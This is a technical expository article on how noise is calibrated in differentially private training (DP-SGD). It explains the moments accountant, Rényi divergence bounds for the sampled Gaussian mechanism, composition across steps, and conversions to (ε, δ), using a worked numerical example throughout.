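# Setting the Noise in Differentially Private Training: The Moments Accountant and Its Refinements

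## Private training and the noise it depends on

Differentially private training fits a machine-learning model to confidential records, such as medical histories or typed messages, with a proven limit on what anyone can learn from the model about a single record. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed the underlying definition, differential privacy, in 2006 for statistical databases. The usual way to apply it to neural networks is DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent is the standard training procedure, which improves a model through many small corrections, each computed from a small random sample of records. DP-SGD caps each record's influence on each correction and then adds random noise. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) set out the version described below.

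*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and finds that private training consistently reduces accuracy, with the noise as one of the main causes. Too little noise, though, would not give the people in the data the privacy they were promised, so whoever runs the training has to work out the smallest amount that still protects them. This is a short calculation for one noisy answer, but training uses the same records thousands of times, and the calculation has to cover all of those uses together.

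### What the guarantee promises

Write M for a randomised procedure, here an entire training run, and D and D′ for two neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. Leaving δ aside, including a record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and close to 3,000 times as likely at ε = 8. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues note in *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide from Google, that analysts typically keep ε below 1 for simple database statistics but accept values up to 10 in deep learning.

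The parameter δ allows for rare outcomes that violate the bound on the ratio. Ponomareva and colleagues explain its size with a worst case in which each record, when present, has probability δ of triggering an output that could not occur without it. An attacker who sees that output knows the record was there, and can expect δn such successes among n records. This is why the usual advice is to keep δ well below 1/n. With 60,000 records, δ = 0.00001 gives δn = 0.6, which is below 1 but not far below. The Gaussian noise in DP-SGD does not fail this badly, because for any smaller δ, a guarantee with a somewhat larger ε also holds.

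"Differ in one record" has three common definitions. Under add-or-remove, D′ lacks a record that D has. Under zero-out, a blank entry replaces the record, so the size of the dataset stays fixed. Under replace-one, a different record replaces it. For a given ε, add-or-remove and zero-out give practically the same guarantee, but replace-one is about twice as strict. In a sum of numbers between −1 and 1, for example, deleting one number moves the sum by at most 1, while swapping a −1 for a 1 moves it by 2. Steinke's *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) shows that an (ε, δ) guarantee under add-or-remove implies (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) under replace-one. *Differentially Private Variational Inference for Non-conjugate Models* (Jälkö, Dikmen and Honkela, 2016) instead doubles the standard deviation of the noise to keep the same ε under replace-one. Comparing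 two reported values of ε therefore requires knowing which definition each one uses.

The unit of protection matters even more. A "record" may be one training example or everything that one person contributed. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a case in which each user supplies up to 20 examples and training guarantees ε = 2 with δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example. For a whole user, this implies ε = 40 with δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is close to no protection.

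### Gaussian noise and the privacy loss

The sensitivity of a numerical query is the largest possible distance between its answers on two neighbouring datasets. The Gaussian mechanism computes the answer and adds independent, normally distributed noise to each coordinate. The noise has standard deviation σ times the sensitivity, where σ is called the noise multiplier.

How much does such a release give away? Anyone who sees the output o can compare how likely it was under the two datasets. The privacy loss is the logarithm of that ratio:

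L(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ).

The loss is random because the output is random. If a number would be 1 with the record and 0 without it, releasing the noisy value y gives a loss of (2y − 1)/(2σ²). With σ = 4, a release of y = 1 gives a loss of 0.03, which is almost no evidence that the record was included. A release of y = 9, two standard deviations above the mean of 1, gives a loss of 0.53, so that output is 1.7 times as likely with the record as without it.

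For Gaussian noise the loss is itself normally distributed, with mean ρ = 1/(2σ²) and variance 2ρ, as Steinke derives. At σ = 4 that means a mean of 0.031 and a standard deviation of 0.25. No finite ε caps a normal variable with certainty, and this is why the Gaussian mechanism needs a δ. A sufficient condition for (ε, δ)-differential privacy is that the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. The exact condition is slightly more generous, because an outcome whose loss only just exceeds ε does little harm:

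δ = E[ max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L)) ].

For one release at σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the sufficient condition gives ε = 1.10 and the exact condition gives ε = 0.93.

### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD applies the Gaussian mechanism to gradients. A record's gradient gives the rate at which the model's error on that record changes as each parameter increases, so moving the parameters slightly in the opposite direction reduces the error. One step starts with N records and the current parameters and runs as follows.

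1. Sample. Each record joins the cohort for this step with probability q, independently of the others. This is Poisson sampling, still the default according to Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*; other ways of drawing batches need calculations of their own.
2. Compute the gradient of every sampled record separately. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. Clip. If a record's gradient g is longer than a chosen length C, shrink it to length C; otherwise leave it alone. In symbols, g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
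4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise of variance σ²C² to each coordinate of the sum.
6. Divide by the expected cohort size, qN.
7. Update the parameters by moving them against this noisy average, by a distance that the learning rate sets.

Without clipping, a gradient can be arbitrarily long, so the sum of gradients has no known sensitivity for setting the noise. Clipping each gradient to a norm of at most C ensures that adding or removing one record moves the sum by at most C. The noisy sum is then divided by the expected cohort size, which is constant. The actual size depends on which records were sampled, so dividing by it would let one record rescale the entire update.

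Of this procedure's settings, only the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T affect the privacy calculation. The clipping norm C has no effect once σ is fixed, because doubling C doubles both a record's largest possible contribution and the noise that hides it. The number of parameters has no effect either, because only the length of the difference between the two sums matters. One can rotate the coordinates so that this difference lies along a single axis, and the noisy sum then has the same distribution along every other axis whether or not the record is present.

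The learning rate does not affect ε, because step 7 works only on a quantity that is already noisy, and any further processing that does not use the data again preserves differential privacy. For the same reason, replacing the plain update with a more elaborate optimiser does not increase ε.

C, the model's size and the learning rate still affect accuracy. With a million parameters and σ = 4, the noise vector has a length of about 4,000C, while the sum of 600 clipped gradients has a length of at most 600C. Trying several values of C on the private data and keeping the best one uses that data again, so the privacy accounting has to include the tuning.

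The example used from here on comes from Abadi and colleagues, with q = 0.01, T = 10,000, δ = 0.00001 and σ = 4. For 60,000 records, the expected cohort would be 600. Under Poisson sampling, each record takes part in an average of 100 steps, with a standard deviation of about 10.

### Why the steps cannot simply be multiplied

Two effects determine the total privacy loss over 10,000 steps. The first, composition, increases it because each step reveals a little more about the same records. Under the simplest composition rule, the steps' ε values add up, and so do their δ values. The rule holds even when each step depends on the results of earlier steps, as in training, where every gradient depends on the current parameters. It also covers an observer who sees every noisy update, not just the finished model.

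Sampling lowers the cost. A record that is absent from a step gives nothing away in it, and an observer who does not know the cohort cannot tell whether the record was there. The proof for Poisson sampling and add-or-remove neighbours is short. With probability 1 − q the record is absent, and the output has exactly the distribution it would have had under D′. With probability q the record is present, and an outcome is at most e^ε times likelier than under D′, plus δ. Averaging the two gives a factor of 1 − q + qe^ε. A step that is (ε, δ)-private for its cohort is therefore

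( ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), qδ )-private

for the whole dataset. For small ε this is close to (qε, qδ). Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gave a general method that recovers and sharpens such results for several kinds of subsample. In the running case, sampling brings the 0.93 of a single release down to 0.015, and its δ from 0.00001 to 0.0000001.

Multiplying the per-step guarantee by T gives a bound too loose to be useful. In the running case, a total δ of 10⁻⁵ leaves each step a δ of 10⁻⁷ before sampling. At σ = 4, that corresponds to an ε of 1.18 before sampling and 0.0224 after it. Over 10,000 steps, the total ε is 224, and a factor of e^224 is too large to give any meaningful privacy protection. Certifying ε = 1.26 by multiplication would require a σ of about 290.

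Multiplication is too pessimistic because it assumes that every step turns out as badly as its guarantee allows. Steinke gives the example of k answers with noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than the normal. The worst total loss occurs only if all k noise values are positive, which has a probability of one in 2^k, or less than one in a million for 20 answers.

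The privacy losses of the steps add up as random variables, so high and low losses partly cancel. The total's mean grows in proportion to the number of steps, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. For 100 Gaussian releases at σ = 4 without sampling, the total loss is normally distributed with mean 3.1 and standard deviation 2.5, and the exact ε at δ = 0.00001 is 13.2. Multiplying the ε of one step by 100 gives 93, with a δ a hundred times larger.

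The strong composition theorem, which Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010, captures much of this cancellation. If each of T steps is (ε₁, δ₁)-private, then for any δ′ > 0 the whole is private with

ε = ε₁ √(2T ln(1/δ′)) + Tε₁(e^ε₁ − 1) and δ = Tδ₁ + δ′.

With δ split evenly between its two parts, this textbook form lowers ε in the running example from 224 to about 17. Abadi and colleagues report a lower strong-composition figure, 9.34. Both are large improvements but still far too high. The same paper introduces the moments accountant, which tracks the distribution of the privacy loss through the whole run. It gives a guarantee of ε = 1.26 for the same training.

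Steinke attributes the waste in strong composition to an unnecessary tail bound. The privacy loss of each Gaussian step is a distribution. Strong composition bounds its tail to reduce it to a single (ε₁, δ₁) pair, then adds up the steps and bounds the tail of the total, although one tail bound at the end would have been enough. The extra bound turns a factor of √log(1/δ) in the formula for ε into log(T/δ). No rule for combining the pairs can fully repair this, because a pair doesn't contain the information that the noise was Gaussian.

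So the task is to find the actual ε for σ = 4 when q = 0.01, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.00001, without discarding the shape of the privacy loss distribution. Calibration does the reverse, finding the smallest σ that achieves a chosen ε. Dong and Özgür list such values of σ for dozens of training set-ups. In one, with the same q and δ as the running case but only 1,000 steps, Poisson sampling needs σ = 1.22 to achieve ε = 1.26.

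## Bounding the privacy loss of one sampled step

One step of DP-SGD releases a noisy vector with as many coordinates as the model has parameters. The distribution of that vector depends on the other records, the current parameters and the cohort that the sampling happened to draw, and a guarantee has to hold for the worst combination of these. With Gaussian noise and Poisson sampling, the worst case is simple enough to write down exactly. An observer sees one number z and has to judge whether it came from

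μ₀ = N(0, σ²) or μ = (1 − q)N(0, σ²) + qN(1, σ²),

where N(m, σ²) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², and the clipping norm C is the unit of length. If the record is missing from the dataset, z comes from μ₀. If the dataset contains it, the record joins the cohort with probability q and shifts the mean to 1, and otherwise it changes nothing. In the running case the two distributions are nearly the same. At z = 4, one standard deviation above zero, the density of μ is only 1.0024 times that of μ₀, and at z = 12 it is 1.0105 times.

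### The log moment

The moments accountant measures how far apart two such distributions are with the log moment of the privacy loss L. If a step's output has distribution P on one dataset and Q on its neighbour, then

K(λ) = ln E[exp(λL)] = ln E[(P(o)/Q(o))^λ], with o drawn from P.

A large λ gives more weight to rare outputs with a high loss. Abadi and colleagues take the largest value of K(λ) over all neighbouring datasets and all possible outputs of earlier steps. These values add up over successive steps, and one conversion at the end yields ε and δ.

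Statisticians had long used almost the same quantity under another name. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) × ln E[(P(o)/Q(o))^α], with o now drawn from Q.

Averaging over Q instead of P adds one power of the ratio, so K(λ) = λ × D_α(P‖Q) with α = λ + 1. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) defines privacy by a bound on this divergence, and most later accounting uses the order α instead of λ. For a Gaussian release without sampling, the divergence is α/(2σ²), or 0.0625 at σ = 4 and α = 2.

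### From a million dimensions to one

The 2016 proof assumes "without loss of generality" that the extra record's gradient lies along the first axis and that the other gradients sum to zero. *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Mironov, Talwar and Zhang, 2019) gives the full argument. It uses three properties of the Rényi divergence, all proved in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012). Here D denotes a dataset D′ with one record x added.

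1. Fix the cohort T that the sampling draws from the other records. Let s be the sum of their clipped gradients and v the clipped gradient of x. Without x, the output is Gaussian around s. With x, it is Gaussian around s with probability 1 − q and around s + v with probability q. Because Poisson sampling decides on each record separately, T has the same distribution whether or not the dataset contains x.
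2. Over all possible cohorts, each output distribution is therefore a mixture, and the two mixtures have the same weights. Rényi divergence is quasi-convex, which means that the divergence between two such mixtures is at most the largest divergence between matching components. It is enough to bound the worst single T. In effect, the proof lets the observer know exactly which other records took part.
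3. Subtract s from both outputs, then use the same rotation as before to point v along the first axis. Divergences of independent coordinates add, and the other coordinates, which hold the same noise under both datasets, contribute zero.
4. What remains is a choice between N(0, σ²) and a mixture whose second component has mean c, the length of v, which is at most 1. Suppose c is below 1. Dividing the output by c moves that mean to 1 and raises the noise to σ/c. Anyone could produce the same pair of distributions from the c = 1 pair by adding further noise. Processing an output never increases the divergence, so c = 1 is the worst case.

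The bound is tight because a dataset reaches it when the other sampled gradients are all zero and the gradient of x has norm at least C. Any remaining looseness must come from later steps of the calculation.

The reduction holds when privacy is measured directly by ε and δ instead of by moments. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) proves that if the one-dimensional pair satisfies the (ε, δ) inequality in both directions, so does the full step. The reduction also extends beyond Gaussian noise. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) starts from any two distributions P and Q that are at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs of an unsampled mechanism. Poisson sampling then replaces P with qP + (1 − q)Q and leaves Q unchanged.

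### Two directions, one of which is always larger

Differential privacy has to hold whichever of the two datasets is the real one, so there are two expectations to bound:

E₁ = E[(μ₀(z)/μ(z))^λ] with z drawn from μ₀, and E₂ = E[(μ(z)/μ₀(z))^λ] with z drawn from μ.

E₁ covers the case where the record is absent, and E₂ covers the case where it is present. K(λ) is the logarithm of the larger of the two. Abadi and colleagues computed both by numerical integration for λ up to 32, which they found sufficient for their settings.

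Integrating E₁ was unnecessary, because Mironov, Talwar and Zhang prove that E₂ is always at least as large. The ratios make this plausible. Since μ is at least (1 − q)μ₀ everywhere, μ₀/μ is at most 1/(1 − q). In the running case, an output from a run without the record therefore has a privacy loss of at most 0.01005. But μ/μ₀ has no upper bound, and a very large z is strong evidence that the record was in the cohort.

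Steinke gives a short proof of a slightly more general result. Let r = μ₁(z)/μ₀(z), where μ₁ = N(1, σ²). When z comes from μ₀, r averages exactly 1, and with α = λ + 1 the two expectations become

E₂ = E[(1 − q + qr)^α] and E₁ = E[(1 − q + qr)^(1−α)].

Swapping μ₀ and μ₁ turns the expression for E₂ into E[r(1 − q + q/r)^α]. For Gaussians this has the same value, because the reflection z → 1 − z exchanges μ₀ and μ₁. Steinke takes a weighted average of the two expressions for E₂, subtracts the one for E₁, and treats the quantity inside the expectation as a function of r. This function is zero at r = 1 and, with suitable weights, convex, so it never falls below its tangent at that point. The tangent averages zero because r averages 1, so E₂ − E₁ is never negative.

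In the running case, the direction hardly matters at low orders, and at order 2 the two divergences differ by about 0.2%. *The Saddle-Point Accountant for Differential Privacy* (2022) proves a similar ordering for the exact δ of a single step.

### The exact formula for whole orders

With only E₂ left to compute, the binomial theorem does the rest when α is a whole number:

E[(1 − q + qr)^α] = Σ C(α, k) (1 − q)^(α−k) q^k E[r^k], with k running from 0 to α.

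C(α, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from α. The ratio of the two normal densities is r = exp((2z − 1)/(2σ²)), so r^k = exp(kz/σ²) × exp(−k/(2σ²)). For z drawn from N(0, σ²), the first factor averages exp(k²/(2σ²)). Hence E[r^k] = exp((k² − k)/(2σ²)), and

K(α − 1) = ln Σ C(α, k) (1 − q)^(α−k) q^k exp((k² − k)/(2σ²)).

Dividing by α − 1 gives the Rényi divergence. This calculation needs no integration, but a program has to add the terms using their logarithms to avoid overflow. At σ = 1 and order 64, the last exponential is e^2016, while the largest double-precision number is about e^709.

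Order 2 can be done by hand. At σ = 4 and q = 0.01 the three terms are

0.9801 + 0.0198 + 0.0001 × 1.0645 = 1.00000645.

The logarithm of this is about 0.0000064, compared with 0.0625 without sampling. Sampling reduces it by a factor of about 9,700, close to 1/q² = 10,000.

A record that takes part in one step out of a hundred might be expected to lose a hundredth as much privacy, not a ten-thousandth. The explanation is that r averages exactly 1. Writing the sum in powers of q(r − 1), the term proportional to q vanishes, and the first one that survives is

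E₂ ≈ 1 + (α(α − 1)/2) × q² × (exp(1/σ²) − 1).

For small q and large σ, the divergence is therefore close to αq²/(2σ²). The factor of q² is consistent with the earlier result that sampling multiplies a small ε by about q. Sampling multiplies the typical privacy loss of a step by about q, and so multiplies the variance of that loss by about q². At low orders, the Rényi divergence is roughly proportional to this variance.

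A cruder proof loses this gain. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) checks privacy proofs mechanically in Isabelle, a proof assistant. Because the sharp results are laborious to formalise, it uses a rule that follows from convexity alone:

D_α(sampled) ≤ (1/(α − 1)) × ln(1 − q + q exp((α − 1) × D_α(unsampled))).

At order 2 in the running case, this gives 0.00064, a hundred times the exact value. The rule is correct, but its bound is proportional to q and does not account for the cancellation.

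### Orders between whole numbers

The binomial sum stops at k = α only if α is a whole number. Fractional orders matter most when the noise is small, because the best order for the final conversion can then be as low as 2 or 3, where the gap between whole orders is large relative to the orders themselves.

Mironov, Talwar and Zhang extend the exact calculation to them with two infinite series. They split the line at

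z₁ = 1/2 + σ² ln(1/q − 1),

the point where 1 − q and qr are equal. To the left of z₁ they expand in powers of qr, which is the smaller quantity there, and to the right in powers of 1 − q. Each term is then the integral of a Gaussian over half a line, which the complementary error function erfc gives directly. The left-hand terms are those of the binomial formula, each multiplied by ½ erfc((k − z₁)/(σ√2)). In the running case z₁ is 74, more than 18 standard deviations from zero, so at low orders the right-hand series adds next to nothing.

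Two simpler methods also give valid upper bounds. Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so one can round the order up, as Steinke suggests. *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant* (Wang, Balle and Kasiviswanathan, 2018) instead interpolates linearly between the values of K at whole λ, which gives an upper bound because K is convex in λ. At order 2.5 in the running case, the exact divergence is 0.0000081, interpolation gives 0.0000086, and rounding up gives 0.0000097.

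### Closed-form bounds and their conditions

The exact sum needs a computer and says little at a glance about how σ and q trade off. The closed-form bounds are easier to read, at a price. Abadi and colleagues prove, as their Lemma 3, that

K(λ) ≤ q²λ(λ + 1)/((1 − q)σ²) + O(q³λ³/σ³),

provided that σ ≥ 1, q < 1/(16σ), and λ is a whole number no larger than σ² ln(1/(qσ)). The running case meets these conditions for λ up to 51. The leading term is about twice the exact value, and the excess comes from one line of the proof. The exact second-order term contains exp(1/σ²) − 1, which the proof replaces with 2/σ². At σ = 4 that means 0.125 in place of 0.0645.

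The O(·) term is a more serious limitation for anyone who has to certify a specific ε. The lemma doesn't state the term's constant, so the formula shows how the privacy loss scales but doesn't give a guarantee for any particular run. The figure of ε = 1.26 came from the numerical integration, not from Lemma 3.

Mironov, Talwar and Zhang give a closed form with no hidden remainder:

D_α ≤ 2q²α/σ², for q ≤ 1/5 and σ ≥ 4,

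with two further limits on the order. To leading order this is four times the exact value. The limit that binds in the running case is α ≤ σ²ℓ/2 − 2 ln σ, where ℓ = ln(1 + 1/(q(α − 1))), and it allows whole orders only up to 14. At σ = 4 and q = 0.01, the divergences compare as follows.

| Order α | Without sampling | Exact, with sampling | 2016 bound, leading term | 2019 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
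| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0000064 | 0.0000126 | 0.0000250 |
| 14 | 0.4375 | 0.0000455 | 0.0000884 | 0.0001750 |
| 20 | 0.625 | 0.0000653 | 0.000126 | does not apply |
| 50 | 1.56 | 0.000167 | 0.000316 | does not apply |
| 100 | 3.13 | 0.000345 | does not apply | does not apply |
| 150 | 4.69 | 0.061 | does not apply | does not apply |
| 200 | 6.25 | 1.62 | does not apply | does not apply |

These factors affect the final ε less than proportionally, because ε grows roughly with the square root of K. Over the 10,000 steps of the running case, the 2019 closed form gives an ε of about 2.5, twice what the same paper's exact sum gives. The exact sum is therefore the better choice for setting noise, and the closed form is suited to rough planning.

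### Mechanisms other than the Gaussian

Wang and colleagues asked what sampling does to an arbitrary mechanism when all one knows is its Rényi divergence ε(j) at each whole order j. Their bound, in a slightly simplified form, is

D_α ≤ (1/(α − 1)) × ln( 1 + q² C(α, 2) × min{4(e^ε(2) − 1), 2e^ε(2)} + 2 Σ q^j C(α, j) e^((j−1)ε(j)) ), where the sum runs from j = 3 to α.

It covers Gaussian noise, Laplace noise and randomised response, in which each person gives a deliberately random answer some of the time. It assumes cohorts of a fixed size and replace-one neighbours, so it isn't directly comparable with the formulas above. With the running case's σ and q, it gives 0.000026 at order 2, four times the exact figure for Poisson sampling.

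Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound, and no general theorem can give a smaller bound. It is the same binomial sum, with exp((k − 1)ε(k)) in place of the Gaussian exponential. Their upper bound is within a constant factor of it. *Poission Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy* (2019) showed that selecting each example by an independent coin toss simplifies and tightens the bounds. For this Poisson sampling with add-or-remove neighbours, Steinke proves that the binomial sum is also a valid upper bound for every mechanism. Setting ε(k) = k/(2σ²) recovers the Gaussian formula exactly.

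### Where the q² saving runs out

In the last three rows of the table, the exact divergence jumps by a factor of nearly 180 between orders 100 and 150, although the order grows by only half. At order 200, sampling reduces the divergence from 6.25 to 1.62, a factor of less than 4.

The cause is the last term of the binomial sum, q^α exp((α² − α)/(2σ²)). Its logarithm is α × ((α − 1)/(2σ²) − ln(1/q)), which is negative at low orders and becomes positive once α exceeds

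1 + 2σ² ln(1/q).

In the running example, that happens at about order 148. At lower orders, the last term is negligible and the q² term dominates. At much higher orders, the last term is nearly the whole sum, and the divergence is roughly α/(2σ²) − ln(1/q). Sampling then subtracts a fixed amount from the divergence, about 4.6 at q = 0.01, instead of dividing it by 10,000.

A moment of high enough order depends mostly on extreme values of z, even though such outputs almost never occur. Beyond z₁ = 74, the evidence that the record was in the cohort outweighs the 99-to-1 odds against it, and the privacy loss rises as fast as it would without sampling.

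Wang and colleagues describe the same phase transition for general mechanisms and place it where qα × exp(ε(α)) is about 1. For the running case, that rule gives an order of about 34, well below the transition in the exact Gaussian sum. The rule does match their own upper bound, whose j = 2 and j = 3 terms are equal at order 34, because that bound lacks the exact sum's cancellations. With Laplace noise, the privacy loss is bounded, so at high orders the divergence levels off at a value proportional to q instead of climbing back towards the unsampled curve.

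At σ = 4 the smallest ε in the running case comes from an order of about 20, which is below the transition. But the position of the transition depends on σ², and at σ = 1 it falls near order 10. At that noise level the exact divergence rises about a thousandfold, from 0.0009 at order 8 to 0.98 at order 12. The closed forms help little in this range, because the 2019 bound requires σ ≥ 4 and Lemma 3 covers λ only up to 4 at σ = 1 and q = 0.01.

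Many private training runs use noise this small. For the 1,000-step run with q = 0.01 that Dong and Özgür list at σ = 1.22, the transition lies near order 15. Under the q² approximation, the best order for converting to ε would be about 16, which is past the transition. The best order in the moments calculation is therefore lower, and the resulting ε is larger than the q² approximation predicts.

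## Adding up the steps and converting to epsilon and delta

At σ = 4 and q = 0.01, one step has a log moment K(λ) of 0.00124 at λ = 19 (order 20), and training takes 10,000 such steps. The two parts of Theorem 2 of Abadi and colleagues give a guarantee for the whole run: log moments add up across steps, and their total limits the probability of a large privacy loss.

### Why log moments add

Two steps are enough to see the argument. The first releases an output o₁ and the second an output o₂, which may depend on o₁, as it does in training. The probability of seeing both outputs is the probability of o₁ times the probability of o₂ given o₁. Dividing this product under D by the same product under D′, and taking logarithms, gives

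L(o₁, o₂) = L₁(o₁) + L₂(o₂, given o₁).

The log moment of the pair is the log of the average of exp(λL₁) × exp(λL₂) over runs on D. We can take this average in two stages, starting with the last step.

1. Hold o₁ fixed and average over o₂. Only the second factor varies. Its average is at most exp(K₂(λ)), whatever o₁ was, because K₂(λ) is by definition the largest value over all possible earlier outputs.
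2. Since exp(K₂(λ)) is a constant, it comes out of the average. What remains is the average of exp(λL₁), which is at most exp(K₁(λ)).

So the log moment of the pair is at most K₁(λ) + K₂(λ). Repeating the argument from the last step back to the first shows that the log moment of all T steps is bounded by the sum K₁(λ) + … + K_T(λ), which is T × K(λ) if the steps are identical. The accountant needs only one running total for each λ.

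This proof holds even if the gradients, parameters and learning rate depend on earlier outputs, but not if the noise multiplier or sampling rate does. If someone chose σ for the second step after looking at o₁, then K₂(λ) would vary with o₁ and could not be factored out of the average. Abadi and colleagues avoid this by fixing the number of steps and the privacy parameters before training starts.

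### From the total to a guarantee

Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative exceeds a threshold with probability at most its average divided by that threshold. Applied to exp(λL), with K now standing for the total over the run, it gives

Pr[L ≥ ε] = Pr[exp(λL) ≥ exp(λε)] ≤ exp(K(λ) − λε).

Call the right-hand side δ, and let B be the set of outcomes whose loss is at least ε. Any set S of outcomes splits into a part inside B and a part outside it. The part inside has probability at most δ under D. Outside B, every outcome is at most e^ε times as likely under D as under D′. Adding the two parts gives

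Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

which is the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy. The argument works for every positive λ, so the accountant may take the best one:

δ = min over λ of exp(K(λ) − λε).

Usually δ is fixed and ε is wanted. Solving for ε, and writing D for the one-step Rényi divergence of order α = λ + 1, gives

ε = min over α of T × D + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

### The running case

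As the order α increases, the total from the steps, T × D, grows, while the term from the tail bound, ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), shrinks. With T = 10,000 and δ = 0.00001, ln(1/δ) is 11.51, and the exact one-step sum gives the following values.

| Order α | Cost of the steps | Price of the tail bound | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 2.88 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 1.60 |
| 17 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 1.27 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 1.26 |
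| 33 | 1.09 | 0.36 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 3.45 | 0.12 | 3.57 |

The best whole order is 20, which gives ε = 1.259, in agreement with the published 1.26. Every whole order from 17 to 23 gives an ε within 2% of the best, so a moderately fine grid of orders is enough.

While the q² approximation from the one-step analysis holds, the best order can be worked out by hand. D is then about αq²/(2σ²), and the two terms balance near

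λ = (σ/q) × √(2 ln(1/δ)/T),

which is 19.2 here. Putting this back into the formula gives

ε ≈ (q/σ) × √(2T ln(1/δ)) + Tq²/(2σ²),

or 1.23, about 2% below the exact answer. The first term dominates, so ε grows with the square root of the number of steps. Abadi and colleagues report figures that fit this pattern. Going from 100 epochs to 400 (an epoch is 1/q steps, here 100) raises their ε from 1.26 to 2.55, about double for four times the training. The exact sum gives 2.58 for the longer run, 1% above the published figure.

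The reported epsilon under strong composition is 9.34 at 100 epochs and 24.22 at 400, so its ratio to the moments accountant's epsilon grows from 7.4 to 9.5.

The same conversion applies to the closed-form bounds. The leading term of Lemma 3 gives a total log moment of 0.0631 × λ(λ + 1). The best choice, λ = 14, yields ε = 1.77, but this is only an estimate because it leaves out the lemma's remainder. The 2019 closed form from *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* gives a valid ε of 2.52, at an order of about 10.6.

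### A better conversion

Markov's inequality bounds the probability that the privacy loss L exceeds ε. The exact δ is the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L)), which is smaller than that probability. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020) bound this average directly in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*. Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues independently proved the same result that year.

The proof looks for the smallest constant c such that

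max(0, 1 − e^(ε − z)) ≤ c × e^((α − 1)z) for every z.

Dividing the left side by the exponential and setting the derivative to zero puts the tightest point at z = ε − ln(1 − 1/α), slightly above ε. The value there is

c = e^(−(α − 1)ε) × (1/(α − 1)) × (1 − 1/α)^α.

Averaging both sides over z = L turns the exponential into the moment that the accountant has already computed. Compared with the Markov bound, δ shrinks by the factor (1/(α − 1)) × (1 − 1/α)^α, which at order 17 is about 1/45. Solved for ε, the result is

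ε = T × D + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(δα)/(α − 1).

In the running case the three terms at order 17 are 0.554, −0.061 and 0.542, which add up to 1.035. Order 16 gives 1.039 and order 18 gives 1.037, so the best order has moved from 20 to 17. With the same noise and the same moments, ε is now 1.04 instead of 1.26. Anyone comparing two reported values of ε should check which conversion each one used, since the conversion alone can account for a gap of this size.

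| One-step bound | ε, Markov conversion | ε, improved conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 closed form | 2.52 | 2.17 |
| Lemma 3, leading term only | 1.77 | 1.49 |
| Exact sum | 1.26 | 1.04 |

### The limit of what moments can certify

In *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*, Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026) settle whether a better formula could get a tighter guarantee from the same moments. They consider an observer who has to decide which of two neighbouring datasets produced an output, and who can make two kinds of error, a false alarm or a miss. A bound on the Rényi divergence at one order rules out some combinations of the two error rates. With bounds at many orders, only the combinations that no bound rules out remain possible.

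The paper proves that this intersection is the best possible conversion. For every point on its boundary, Riess and colleagues construct a mechanism with two possible outputs, a form of randomised response, that satisfies the bound at every order and has exactly the error rates at that point. Any stronger guarantee would be false for that mechanism. The full curve of error rates also depends on the orders between 0.5 and 1, which standard accountants leave out. In practice one computes the curves on a dense grid of orders from 0.5 to 100, which takes a few hundred milliseconds.

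Riess and colleagues give no figure for DP-SGD, but the gain over the improved conversion is tiny in the running case. At order 17, the two-output mechanism that the improved conversion guards against raises its alarm with probability 0.00017 on one dataset and 0.000057 on the other. Its moment, the average of exp(16L), is the sum of one term for each output. The improved conversion keeps the alarm term and drops the other, which is about 1 in a total of about 7,000. Restoring the dropped term lowers ε by about 0.00001, and allowing fractional orders lowers it by roughly another 0.0001. When δ is small and the run is long, there is no practical reason to replace the improved conversion. Canonne and colleagues compared it with the optimal conversion at a single order and found very similar results, but the optimal conversion was numerically unstable for small δ.

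So the remaining looseness comes from treating the moments as upper bounds. In the running case, the total privacy loss is close to normal, with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.25. It exceeds 1.26 with probability less than one in a million, while the Markov bound allows for ten in a million. Both conversions must hold for every mechanism that satisfies the same moment bounds, including two-output mechanisms that concentrate their risk where the bound is weakest. The accountant uses the fact that the noise is Gaussian to compute the moments, but the conversion does not use it.

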